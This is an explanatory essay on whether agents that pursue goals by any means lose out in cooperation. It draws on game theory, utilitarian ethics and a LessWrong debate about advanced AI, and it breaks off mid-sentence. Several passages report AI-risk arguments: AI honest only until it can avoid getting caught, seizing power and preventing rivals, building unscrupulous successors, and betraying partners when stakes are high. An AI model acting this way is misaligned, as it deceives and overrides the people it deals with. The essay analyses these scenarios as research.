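# Are agents that pursue distant goals by any means at a disadvantage in cooperation?

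## What is the claim, and which agents is it about?

A maximiser is an agent that ranks its possible actions only by how far it expects each one to advance some long-run goal. It gives no weight of its own to the means. If a lie would serve the goal slightly better than the truth, a maximiser lies. Most people also have preferences about how they get what they want. Someone who would rather not lie, even where the lie would work and nobody would ever find out, has a process concern: a preference about how one acts that does not derive from the results of so acting. A rule-keeper is an agent that pursues goals but has process concerns strong enough to rule out some profitable actions. Either kind of agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. (Economists often use "maximiser" more loosely, for anyone with consistent preferences, and in that sense a scrupulously honest person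 can be a maximiser too. The narrower sense is the one that matters for trust.)

Philosophers and game theorists have long asked whether being willing to use any means puts an agent at a disadvantage when it needs help from others. The question has come up again in arguments about advanced AI, because some theorists expect very capable AI systems to be maximisers. Two commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments take place, gave opposing answers in a short exchange under a post that criticised AI safety theory for relying on that expectation.

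One of them, who writes as faul_sname, observed that people, companies and countries do not look much like maximisers. Many people will not lie even when they think a lie would help them and are confident they would get away with it. faul_sname expects that wherever many agents deal with one another, they come under pressure to have strong preferences of this kind about their immediate actions, and to make those preferences easy for others to see. On this view, agents that predictably pursue a long-term goal by any means will have more trouble finding cooperators. If so, scruples are not peculiar to humans, and future intelligent machines will have something like them. Scruples need not be much of a handicap either. A person who wants to get very rich but refuses to murder anyone loses few opportunities by refusing, and would gain little by putting an exact negative dollar value on a murder.

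Jeremy Gillen, who has written about how advanced AI could go wrong, agreed that the pressure exists but doubted that process concerns are the best response to it. Gillen thought that commitments others can read would work better, as would a decision theory under which keeping a bargain is rational. Evolution probably had more trouble producing these because they require more intelligence to be useful. Gillen also thought that the pressure might produce something less than full honesty. Rules such as honesty towards one's own tribe, or "honest-unless-I-can-definitely-get-away-with-it", are easy to learn and useful, and in a very honest society a little dishonesty is an advantage.

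They also disagreed about the meaning of "going hard", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. faul_sname took it to include a willingness to disregard conventions, and harm to bystanders, whenever these get in the way. Gillen answered that an agent would defeat its own purpose by ruining cooperation it needs, and that an agent which cares a great deal about bystanders can go hard too. This is fair, but it covers two quite different agents, and faul_sname's claim can be tested only on the first. That agent refrains from cheating because it would lose partners, and will cheat once that reason lapses. The second cares about honesty, or about the people it deals with, for their own sake.

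### Distant goals, unbounded goals and indifference to means

The phrase "a long-term goal at any cost" combines three features that can occur separately. First, the goal may be distant. How far ahead it reaches is the agent's horizon, which game theorists measure in repeated games by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a very patient player. Second, the goal may be unbounded, so that more is always better. Third, the agent may be indifferent to means. A couple saving for a grandchild's education have a distant but bounded goal, and they would not normally steal to reach it. A swindler who wants only tonight's takings has a short horizon and no scruples. A stamp collector may want more stamps without limit but still pay for all of them.

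faul_sname predicts that others will distrust agents because they are willing to use any means. Having distant goals might instead make an agent more trustworthy, since a patient agent has more future dealings to lose. An unbounded goal makes the problem worse, because the agent never reaches a point where it has enough and can pass up a profitable betrayal.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why advanced AI may be hard to align with human wishes, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls preferences "consequentialist" when they rank courses of action by the expected state of the world afterwards, typically long afterwards. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent is acting. In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes imagines an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather power itself and hand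 it over later. An AI that wants the person to hold power continuously could not do that. It still judges by results, but those results include what happens in the intervening years, which rules out many of the nastier methods.

Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences and thinks it could also have others, so the contrast between maximiser and rule-keeper is partly one of degree. Process concerns vary in strength and scope. In the strict form, a side constraint, the agent excludes an act whatever it would achieve. In weaker forms, a large enough gain outweighs the concern. On scope, a commenter under *Foom & Doom 2* objected that an AI with a preference against committing murder itself might build a successor without that preference, much as a person who hates touching insects gets someone else to pick them up. A partner who wants protection from betrayal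 therefore needs to know whether the other side's scruples cover what it gets others to do.

A maximiser, as defined, need not be selfish. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that algorithms which search for whatever actions best achieve an objective turn mild aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which could be done by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes would in principle be content with a ruthless AI that ruled the universe and made an excellent future for everyone, though he considers any attempt to create one very dangerous.

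A selfish maximiser and a moral one give a partner different reasons for caution. A charity director who counts only lives saved includes the partner's losses in the sum, and so passes up many betrayals that a swindler would commit. But the director will break a contract with a supplier if the money saves more lives elsewhere. The director may even sacrifice a great deal personally to do so, and then the supplier gains little by threatening the director's own comfort.

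### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists usually study these conflicts through two small games. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the structure of the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the numbers in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, one player's points are as follows, and the other player's are the mirror image:

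| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting brings 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, so two players who care only about their points both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The temptation is what a player gains immediately by betraying a partner instead of cooperating, which here is T − R, or 2 points.

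The players need not be selfish for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not done so. Two charities with different causes can be caught in the dilemma as easily as two thieves, but two maximisers with exactly the same goal cannot, because each counts the other's success as its own. The points measure only results, so a rule-keeper who cooperates here may have added them up correctly but also care about something else.

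In a trust game, one player chooses whether to trust another, who can then honour or betray that trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of the experimental literature, describe an early version by the economist David Kreps. If the first player declines to trust, both get $0. If the first player trusts and the second honours the trust, both get $10. If the second betrays it, the second gets $15 and the first loses $5. A first player who cares only about money should trust when the chance of honour is better than one in three, since at exactly one in three the expected gain is 10 × ⅓ − 5 × ⅔ = 0. But a second player who is known to care only about money, and who will never meet the first again, will take the $15 if trusted. The first player foresees this and declines to trust, so the second gets nothing, whereas a second player known to follow a rule of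 honouring trust would have got $10.

That is faul_sname's claim in its simplest form, and it depends on what the first player knows about the second. Conduct alone is a poor guide to motive. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by James Cox. In one version, the first player can send any part of a sum of money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player can return any amount. First players sent $5.97 on average, and still sent $3.63 when the recipients had no way to return anything. Second players returned $4.94 on average, but gave $2.06 even when nobody had trusted them with anything. Some of what looked like trust, or like repayment of trust, was therefore generosity, and an observer who saw only the transfers could not have told the motives apart. Motives are visible when others can tell, better than by chance, why an agent cooperates.

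Reputation, commitment and partner choice can each change the outcome of such games without changing anyone's motives. Reputation is what others believe an agent will do, based on its past conduct. In the lending game of Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also mention, a borrower of unknown character deals with several lenders, so repaying one can help it get a loan from the next. Commitment is a step that removes or penalises the agent's later option to betray, in a way that others can check. If the second player in Kreps's game first deposits $6 with a third party and forfeits it by betraying, betrayal brings $9 and honouring the trust brings $10, so even a swindler honours it. Partner choice is agents' freedom to pick whom they deal with and to leave partners they distrust.

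Game theorists model partner choice by adding a third move to the prisoner's dilemma: stay out, for a payoff between P and R. Suppose that payoff is 2. A player who intends to cooperate should then play only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, so an agent with a bad enough reputation gets 2 where a trusted cooperator gets 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which people who intended to cooperate did better once they could stay out, and people who intended to defect generally did worse. In some conditions the cooperators did better than the defectors. People apparently judged others by their own inclinations rather than by detecting their motives, so cooperators expected cooperation and played, while defectors expected defection and stayed out.

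### What would make the claim true

"At a disadvantage in cooperation" can mean that maximisers betray their partners more often than rule-keepers do, that others believe they betray more often, or that they end up with less. These don't always occur together. An embezzler whom nobody suspects betrays partners without losing any. A patient trader with a cold manner may lose business because others wrongly expect betrayal. An agent that betrays often and is known for it can still finish ahead if its successful betrayals bring in more than its lost dealings would have. The fair comparison is with a rule-keeper of the same abilities and goals. For a moral maximiser, "less" has to mean less of what it is trying to bring about, such as lives saved.

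An agent that betrays its partners more often will not necessarily end up with less. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that a maximiser which cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where cooperation serves its interests will not cooperate in the other 5 per cent, though people often assume it will. But with those illustrative figures in Kreps's game, trusting the maximiser is still worth $9.25 on average, compared with $10 for trusting a perfect rule-keeper and nothing for staying out. Partners with no better option should therefore keep dealing with it. This changes if the maximiser saves its betrayals for occasions when a great deal is at stake, as one would expect it to. Once partners lose more than $190 in each of those few cases, they do better on average by staying out. People may also stop trusting sooner than these calculations justify. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser,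 whose experiment Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi summarise, found that participants demanded better odds before relying on another person than before accepting a lottery with the same payoffs to themselves, which suggests that being betrayed hurts more than bad luck.

Whether a maximiser is at a disadvantage therefore depends largely on whether potential partners can see its motives. A maximiser that has behaved well so far has the same record as a rule-keeper, so partners who can see only past conduct have no grounds for treating it differently. Partners who can see something of why it behaved well can avoid it before it has betrayed anyone, but only if they have someone else to deal with. Workers in a town with one employer, or a small state beside a large one, may completely distrust the stronger party and still deal with it.

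It also matters whether the gain from betrayal is brief or lasting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who betrays a steady partner gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. Two later rounds are enough to leave a patient player worse off overall. But if a betrayal secured 5 points in every round from then on, the player would be better off however patient they were. Seizing a treasury or an army can bring this kind of lasting gain.

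Finally, an agent may not need partners at all. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers the opposite of faul_sname's argument, that AIs with purely consequentialist preferences will outcompete all others. He finds it weak because he mainly expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent any rival from emerging, and he thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. An AI equal to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would be strong enough, he argues, and von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist. This objection doesn't depend on partners shunning pure consequentialists. If Byrnes is right, the winning AI might or might not have scruples, and once it had won, other agents' trust would make no difference to what it could achieve.

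## Can agents who judge only by outcomes make promises and rely on them?

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that a society of well-meaning maximisers would lose the use of promises and truth-telling. His target was act-utilitarianism, the doctrine that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. An act-utilitarian is therefore a maximiser whose goal is the general good. Hodgson imagined a society in which everyone was a highly rational act-utilitarian and knew that everyone else was too. He argued that they would do worse than people who followed ordinary moral rules, even though they would never misapply their principle.

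The argument depends on expectations, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays it out in eleven steps. A promise is useful because the person who receives it can plan around it. Suppose that Ada is a nurse, Ben has a stock of vaccine, and both want only to save as many lives as possible. They will save ten lives if they meet in a remote village on Saturday, six if they meet in town, and none if they don't meet. Ada promises to be in the village, and then they lose touch.

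Ben has to decide where to take the vaccine. If Ada were a rule-keeper, he could rely on her promise, because she would go to the village simply for having said so. As a maximiser, she will go only if that saves more lives than going to town, which it does only if Ben is there too. So Ben has to ask whether Ada expects him. She will expect him only if she thinks he has a reason to go, and his only reason would be that he expects her. This reasoning is circular, so her promise doesn't help him decide, and Ada faces the same problem in predicting what Ben will do.

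Truth-telling involves the same circularity. If Ada could phone Ben to say she was in the village, the call would do good only if he believed her. He would believe her only if he thought she had a reason to be truthful, and she would have one only if she expected him to believe her. If she expected him to assume the opposite of whatever she said, she would do better to say she was in town.

This shows at most that people had better not live by act-utilitarianism, not that the theory is false. But if Hodgson is right, maximisers are at a disadvantage in cooperation even when nobody is selfish or doubts anyone else's motives.

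### Singer and Lewis on breaking the circle

Peter Singer replied in 1972, in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?*, that even a very small reason to tell the truth would be enough to break the circle. Ben has no good reason to believe or disbelieve Ada, so there is an even chance that he will believe her. Ada then does better to tell the truth, because a statement can be true in only one way and false in many. If Ben asks which of ten villages she is in, a true answer that he believes takes him to the right one, whereas a false answer that he disbelieves still leaves him nine to choose from. Ben can work this out, so he becomes more willing to believe her, which gives her more reason to be truthful. One objection, in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, is that the advantage disappears when a question has only two possible answers, because a lie that Ben disbelieves then guides him just as well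 as a truth that he believes.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Regan found a larger gap in Singer's reply, which is that Ben might ignore what Ada says. J. L. Mackie, another of Hodgson's critics, had suggested that two utilitarians about to collide on a pavement could avoid the collision if one called out "Go to your left!", since the other could see no purpose in the shout except to help them both. Regan answered that this works because English speakers already use words to communicate. If nobody did, a passer-by would have better reason to think that Mackie was enjoying the sensations in his throat. Regan accepted that such replies refute Hodgson's claim that act-utilitarians *cannot* use agreements, but they do not show that act-utilitarians are certain to succeed in using them.

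Singer also thought that utilitarians could manage without promises in the ordinary sense. Ada could tell Ben that she now expects to go to the village, and will go unless something else would do more good, counting the harm to him if he has relied on her. If Ben can believe this, Singer argued, he has everything valuable in a promise. Singer thereby concedes that the promise itself gives Ada no reason to go, and Ben's expectations will surely be less firm than they would be after an ordinary promise. But Ben is not obviously worse off. If Ada learns on Saturday morning that she could save fifteen lives elsewhere, Ben also wants her to go there, because she has already taken into account the ten they would have saved together. A forecast is worse than a promise mainly for a partner who wants something different from Ada or doubts her estimates of the outcomes.

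Singer's remaining suggestion was that utilitarians would keep promises in order to support a valuable practice. One kept promise does very little for a practice, however, so a modest gain from breaking it would usually outweigh that reason. Hodgson's answer was that people who trained themselves to keep promises which their principle told them to break would have partly given up the principle. (Derek Parfit later argued that a theory may consistently tell people to acquire dispositions whose results it condemns.)

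David Lewis was not a utilitarian, but he thought Hodgson's argument failed. *What Would Lewis Do?*, an essay on Lewis's ethics, quotes him as saying that "consequentialism is all wrong as everyday ethics". In the abstract of *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), reproduced on PhilArchive, Lewis objects that Hodgson tacitly assumes his utilitarians can reason only from the premises he uses to describe them. Real agents also know other things, such as that people around them have usually told the truth.

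With that knowledge, truthfulness can sustain itself as a convention, which is roughly a regularity that each person has reason to follow as long as others do. If Ben generally believes Ada, she saves more lives by being truthful, and if she is generally truthful, he saves more by believing her. Other conventions could sustain themselves too. If Ada always named the wrong place and Ben always went to the other one, they would meet just as reliably, and neither could improve matters by changing alone. Unfortunately, if Ada talked at random and Ben ignored her, neither could improve matters by changing alone either. Lewis therefore concedes part of Hodgson's case, namely that rationality and goodwill do not determine which of these arrangements people will be in, even when everyone knows that everyone has them.

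Agents who judge only by outcomes could base their expectations of each other on past experience, but then the first success needs explaining. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Lewis begs the question by appealing to precedent. A precedent is a past success, and agents guided only by the principle of utility had no reason to expect the first one. Piper argues that a lucky success would not help either, because such agents would not recognise it as a solution. Having no expectations of each other, they face an almost unlimited range of possible acts, from going to the tennis courts as agreed to breaking a window or doing a headstand.

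This last step seems too strong. Ada and Ben know where the patients are, so even without conventions they can see that meeting in the village matters and headstands do not. If they once happened to meet there after Ada had said "village", both would have a little evidence that it would happen again. But Piper is right that Lewis explains why truthfulness persists better than he explains how it starts. It has to start from something other than utilitarian reasoning, such as luck, or habits that people formed before they became utilitarians, a possibility John Rawls put to Piper. This is a minor difficulty for a maximiser that arrives among people who already keep promises, but a serious one for a population of maximisers with no history.

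### Why agents with one goal escape the prisoner's dilemma

Ada and Ben can fail to meet, but neither has any wish to exploit the other. Suppose that they play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section but care only about the total, whoever gets the points. Adding the two players' points together leaves one number in each cell:

| Total points | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
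| **Ada cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5 | 2 |

If Ben cooperates, Ada's cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6. If he defects, it raises the total from 2 to 5. She should cooperate either way, and so should he. Defecting against a cooperator would gain 2 points for a player who counted only their own score, but it lowers the total by 1.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, drew the general lesson that if a theory gives everyone common aims, those aims are never bound to suffer when each person successfully follows it. Consequentialism is such a theory. It gives all agents at all times and places the same aim, as Pettit (2024) writes in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, citing Parfit. Two parents who each put their own child first do not share an aim in this sense, so they can still face the dilemma.

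Regan proves that if each agent in a group of any size has an act that serves the common goal at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do, then no other combination of acts would have a better result than everyone's doing those acts. If the agents start from any other combination and switch to those acts one at a time, no switch can make the result worse, so the final result must be at least as good as the first.

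The proof refutes a familiar objection to act-utilitarianism, which is that utilitarians will all cross a lawn and ruin it because each crossing saves time and does little harm. In Regan's two-person version, the outcome is worth 10 if neither Charlotte nor Emily crosses, 11 if exactly one does, and 8 if both do. If Charlotte is crossing, Emily would lower the value by 3 by crossing too, so act-utilitarianism requires her to go around. Two utilitarians who each did what the principle required, given what the other was doing, would therefore never both cross.

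### Coordination and Regan's solution

The lawn poses another problem, because the best outcome requires exactly one of them to cross. Charlotte and Emily are in the same position, so if they reason alike, they will either both cross or both go round. J. J. C. Smart, a leading defender of act-utilitarianism, suggested that in cases like this each person should choose at random, using the odds that would be best if everyone used them. Here each would cross with a probability of one in four, which gives an average value of 10.25. That is better than the 10 they get if both go round, but less than the 11 they get if only one crosses.

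Ada and Ben should do the same thing, but they can still go wrong when they do. Their numbers come from Regan's main example, in which two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best they could given what the other did. Similarly, if Ada and Ben both go to town, neither has made a mistake by act-utilitarian standards, but four people die whom they could have saved. Regan concludes that a group can achieve its best possible result only if every member acts as act utilitarianism requires, but that every member can do so without the group achieving that result. Sachs (2004) builds on this to argue, against Parfit, that act consequentialism can defeat itself. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a common aim guarantees that each person's success need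 not lead to a bad result for all, but doesn't guarantee the best result.

It may seem obvious that two rational people would both go to the village, and Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, relied on a similar thought. *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* (Piper 1978) quotes his claim that enlightened utilitarians could not justify lies that would do harm if others in their position told them, since they would have no reason to expect those others to act differently. Regan agrees that Ada and Ben obviously ought to go to the village, but denies that act-utilitarianism tells them to. It tells Ada to go wherever Ben is going. A prior agreement doesn't change this, because Ada and Ben satisfy the principle if they both keep the agreement and also if they both break it.

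In practice the agreement would probably work. Ada should go to the village if she thinks there is more than a three-in-eight chance that Ben will, since at exactly three in eight both places offer 3.75 lives on average. If she has no idea what Ben will do and treats it as an even chance, she should still go. But Regan shows that this depends on the particular numbers. If the result when Whiff alone pushes is changed to 5, two agents who each give the other an even chance of pushing will get that result, because Whiff will push and Poof won't.

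Larger groups can find it harder to escape a bad outcome. Regan borrows Gerald Barnes's case of a tyrant with 1,000 subjects. If 500 of them rise at once, the tyrant will fall, but the police will execute any smaller group and anyone who tries to organise a revolt. If nobody rises, every subject has acted correctly as an act-utilitarian, since nobody could have achieved anything alone. All 1,000 might be devoted to the general good and still stay at home because each believes the others are selfish and timid.

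Regan's solution, which he calls cooperative utilitarianism, is that each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how those who are not cooperating behave. Ada must first be willing to do her part in a joint plan. She then works out who else is willing, understands the situation and can recognise other cooperators, and what everyone else will do. Finally, she identifies the best plan for the cooperators and does her part. If Ben is a cooperator, she goes to the village. If he is set on going to town, she goes to town, as an act-utilitarian would.

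People who successfully follow this procedure do as well as they can as a group, however many of them there are. Regan proves that no theory which only tells each agent which act to perform can guarantee this, so cooperative utilitarianism must also require certain attitudes and beliefs. Their sole purpose is to get better results for the group, so they are not process concerns. But the agent no longer treats other people's choices as fixed facts to which it must respond. Hayward (2023) argues similarly in *Doing Our "Best"?* that morality cannot consist only in reacting to the world as each agent finds it, because what moral agents think they ought to do partly determines what they will do.

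### Outsiders, and allies who disagree

Ada's hardest step is identifying the other cooperators, which she can do only if she can tell something about their motives. This is manageable among people who share a goal and know that they do. Regan calls coordination between act-utilitarians the easiest of the problems Hodgson raised. He thinks act-utilitarians would find it harder to convince distrustful believers in ordinary morality that they would keep their word, or to convince criminals that they would carry out a threat.

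Hodgson argued that a ruler known to be an act-utilitarian could not deter anyone. If the ruler punishes only to deter, and everyone knows how many opportunities for crime there will be, the ruler will not punish the last crime, because there is nothing left to deter. Everyone knows this, so punishing the second-to-last crime could not deter the last, and the ruler will not punish that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier crime. Regan replied that the argument assumes nothing the ruler does can affect what people expect. If punishing one thief makes the next one nervous, punishment has good consequences, and the ruler has a reason to inflict it.

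Outsiders can therefore learn to predict a maximiser, but its calculations can't reassure them as Ada's could reassure Ben. When Ada breaks her word to save fifteen lives instead of ten, Ben gets more of what he wants. When the charity director breaks a promise to the supplier, the supplier just loses money. A maximiser's promises give the least security to partners like the supplier, because the maximiser may gladly accept their loss.

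Allies can end up in much the same position if they disagree about the facts. Regan lists several ways cooperation can fail between people who both mean well. Poof may be wrong about which combination of acts is best, or may understand the situation but wrongly believe that Whiff is selfish. In either case Poof doesn't push, and the best Whiff can do is not push either.

A disagreement about methods can even bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that Ada and Ben each have one grant to give and both still want only to save lives. They agree that a grant to the local hospital would save three. Ada is convinced that a grant for a certain new drug would save four, and that the drug Ben favours is useless. Ben believes the reverse. By Ada's estimate, the total number of lives saved is:

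| Ada's estimate | Ben funds the hospital | Ben funds his drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada funds the hospital** | 6 | 3 |
| **Ada funds her drug** | 7 | 4 |

Ben's estimates are the mirror image. Each expects to save one more life by funding their own favoured drug than by funding the hospital, whatever the other does. Yet both expect more lives to be saved if both fund the hospital than if both fund their drugs. So both would like an agreement to fund the hospital, but each would have a reason to break it, just as two players with different goals would.

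The remedy is to share evidence. If Ada and Ben gave each other's opinion equal weight, both would value each drug at two lives, less than the hospital's three, and the dilemma would disappear. But Ada may think that Ben is being stubborn. She estimates that a false report that got him to switch to the hospital would save three lives, and she has no scruple about lying. Ben knows this, so he has reason to discount what she tells him about the drugs, even when it is true.

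## Does caring about the distant future make an agent more trustworthy or less?

When a maximiser's partner doesn't share its goal, as Ben shared Ada's, it keeps its word only when that serves its own goal, usually because it wants further dealings. How much it values further dealings depends on how much it cares about the future. An agent with a discount factor of δ values a point in the next round at δ points now, and a point in the round after that at δ². One point in every round, starting now, is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) points, which is 2 if δ is 0.5 and 100 if δ is 0.99.

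### Why patience supports cooperation

Suppose that two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates gets R = 3 in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who betrays the other gets T = 5 today and P = 1 in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

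R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 points and betrayal 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7. Neither player needs scruples to prefer cooperation above the threshold, so a maximiser with a long horizon will cooperate where one with a short horizon will betray.

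A long horizon encourages cooperation only if the relationship is likely to last. If there is a 60 per cent chance after each round that the players will never meet again, even an agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.999 values the next round at only about 0.4 of this one, and it defects. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies a case where the players' own actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently. Fear of such an ending can remove even a very patient player's incentive to build a reputation. An agent that cares about the year 2200 has no special reason to be honest with someone it will deal with only once, unless others will hear how it behaved.

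Patience also makes many other arrangements possible. According to the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could guarantee themselves alone. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects in every third round. The first would average 2 points and the second about 3.7, and both would do better than the 1 point they would get from permanent defection. Patient players will therefore keep to the pattern if any departure from it leads to permanent defection. But permanent defection is also a pattern that can sustain itself, so the theorem shows that patient maximisers can cooperate, not that they will or that the terms will be fair.

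### Cooperation when everyone knows the last round

The argument for cooperation fails if both players know when the game will end. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and the reasoning that Hodgson applied to the ruler's punishments then leads them to defect in every earlier round too. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player is enough to explain cooperation in a game with a fixed number of rounds. One player, Col, thinks there is a slight chance that the other, Row, always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Col's previous move. Row actually wants to maximise its own payoff. If Row defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Col learns the truth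 and both defect from then on. Row therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain.

With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that Row will play tit-for-tat for certain while more than 602 rounds remain if Col puts the chance at 1 per cent, or more than 62 if Col puts it at 10 per cent. These numbers don't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 100,000 rounds the uncertain ending takes up less than 1 per cent of play. They are also very loose upper limits. Kreps and colleagues mention a case where the formula allows for ten rounds with some defection, although one would expect defection only in the last round.

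Even if Col knows that Row is a maximiser, Row will still imitate tit-for-tat as long as Row isn't sure that Col knows. Col will play along because the pretence benefits them both. The pretence fails only if Row's motives are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Doubt about a partner's tastes has a weaker effect on cooperation than doubt about whether the partner follows a rule. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates in return. If only one player might be like this, both defect throughout. If both might be, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also never start.

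Andreoni and Miller tested this theory directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. But doubt about motives is only one possible explanation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can also arise when the players are very slightly unsure how many rounds there will be.

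### What a patient maximiser gains by acting like a rule-keeper

A maximiser may deal with a long series of partners, each of whom meets it only once but knows its record. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use a small game that suits this case. They leave the players nameless, but one can think of a restaurant that chooses how carefully to cook, and of a new customer each night who chooses between a full dinner and a snack. The restaurant's payoff comes first in each cell:

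| | Customer orders dinner | Customer orders a snack |
|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant is careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Restaurant is careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The restaurant always gets 1 more point by cooking carelessly. A customer who expects careless cooking orders a snack, and the customer and the restaurant each get 1 point. If customers were sure the restaurant would cook carefully, they would order dinner and the restaurant would get 2. A customer should order dinner if careful cooking is more likely than not.

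*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved that a patient enough maximiser can get almost the full 2 points, as long as customers think there is some chance that it is committed to being careful. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), give a short proof. Suppose that customers start with a 1 per cent belief that the owner is a rule-keeper who always cooks carefully. If a customer thinks careful cooking is no more than 50 per cent likely and the meal turns out to be careful, the belief that the owner is a rule-keeper at least doubles. After six such nights it is at least 64 per cent, and a seventh doubling would take it above 100. So if the restaurant always cooks carefully, at most six customers can be that doubtful. If the initial belief were one in a million, the limit would be nineteen.

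The restaurant gets nothing on those nights and 2 points on all the others. With δ = 0.99, this is worth at least 1.88 points a night on average, even if all six sceptics come first. With δ = 0.5, it guarantees only 0.03 points, and the restaurant may do better to cook carelessly and take 1. Good conduct is therefore worthwhile only for a patient owner. The maximiser also benefits from the existence of rule-keepers, or at least from other people's belief in them, because people with that belief can take its early good conduct as a sign that it is a rule-keeper.

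This argument fails in games where nobody can show good conduct without first being trusted, such as Kreps's trust game, because a customer who stays away learns nothing about the cooking. It can also fail if the partner is long-lived. Wolitzky explains that a regular partner may suspect that the other side will behave well only until the partner starts to rely on it, and will then do its worst. No amount of good behaviour can refute this suspicion, because the suspected plan would also involve behaving well at first.

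### Cooperation as a sign of patience

In the models above, partners don't know whether an agent follows a rule. They may instead not know how far ahead it looks. Julien Lie-Panis and Jean-Baptiste André proposed a model of this kind in 2022, and *Investing in cooperation*, by Lie-Panis and Hilbe, sets out a version of it. One actor plays a trust game with a series of strangers, who know only whether the actor honoured or betrayed the last person who trusted it. Only the actor knows its own discount factor.

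In the only equilibrium with any cooperation, strangers trust newcomers and actors whose last act was honest, and refuse anyone whose last act was a betrayal. An actor honours trust if its discount factor δ is at least c/b, where b is the benefit of being trusted and c is the cost of honouring that trust. In Kreps's game, being trusted brings the actor $15 and honouring the trust costs it $5, so any actor with δ of at least one third is patient enough to be honest. Strangers also need at least a one-in-three chance of honesty, so they will trust a newcomer if at least a third of all actors are patient enough.

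The model also works only if some actors are impatient. If everyone were patient, a past betrayal would be no evidence about future conduct, so strangers would have no reason to refuse to deal with the betrayer, and the threat of refusal would no longer deter betrayal.

Even patient people may cheat when honesty requires a large sacrifice. Lie-Panis and Hilbe therefore let the actor give up points in advance to reduce that sacrifice. Suppose that an actor gains 1 point from being trusted and loses 0.9 by honouring that trust. A patient actor (δ = 0.75) will cheat. If it could reduce the loss to 0.3, it would give up as much as 1.35 points to do so and would then be honest, while an impatient actor (δ = 0.25) would give up nothing. In *Cooperation investments*, they apply this idea to the work people put into learning to resolve conflicts or training for a role in a team. When others can see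 such an investment, it is a sign of good intentions, because it is worthwhile only for someone who means to stay.

Nobody in this model has process concerns, so trust depends only on how far ahead a partner looks, and strangers should look for a maximiser with a very distant goal. Some evidence links patience and cooperation in people. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2019), in *Patience predicts cooperative synergy*, report that patient people cooperate more where cooperation conflicts with the wish to outdo others, and that impatient people seem to care more about outdoing others. This suggests that patient people may cooperate partly because they are less competitive, not because they have added up future gains. In experiments by Koelle and Lauer (2024), people cooperated less when the benefits came later and more when the costs came later, as expected of people who discount the future.

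### Gains that last

So far a betrayal has brought a single gain. Suppose that a player who normally gets R in every round has an unusual chance to gain g extra points by betraying a partner once. Afterwards the player gets P in every round instead of R. The later losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), so the player resists if

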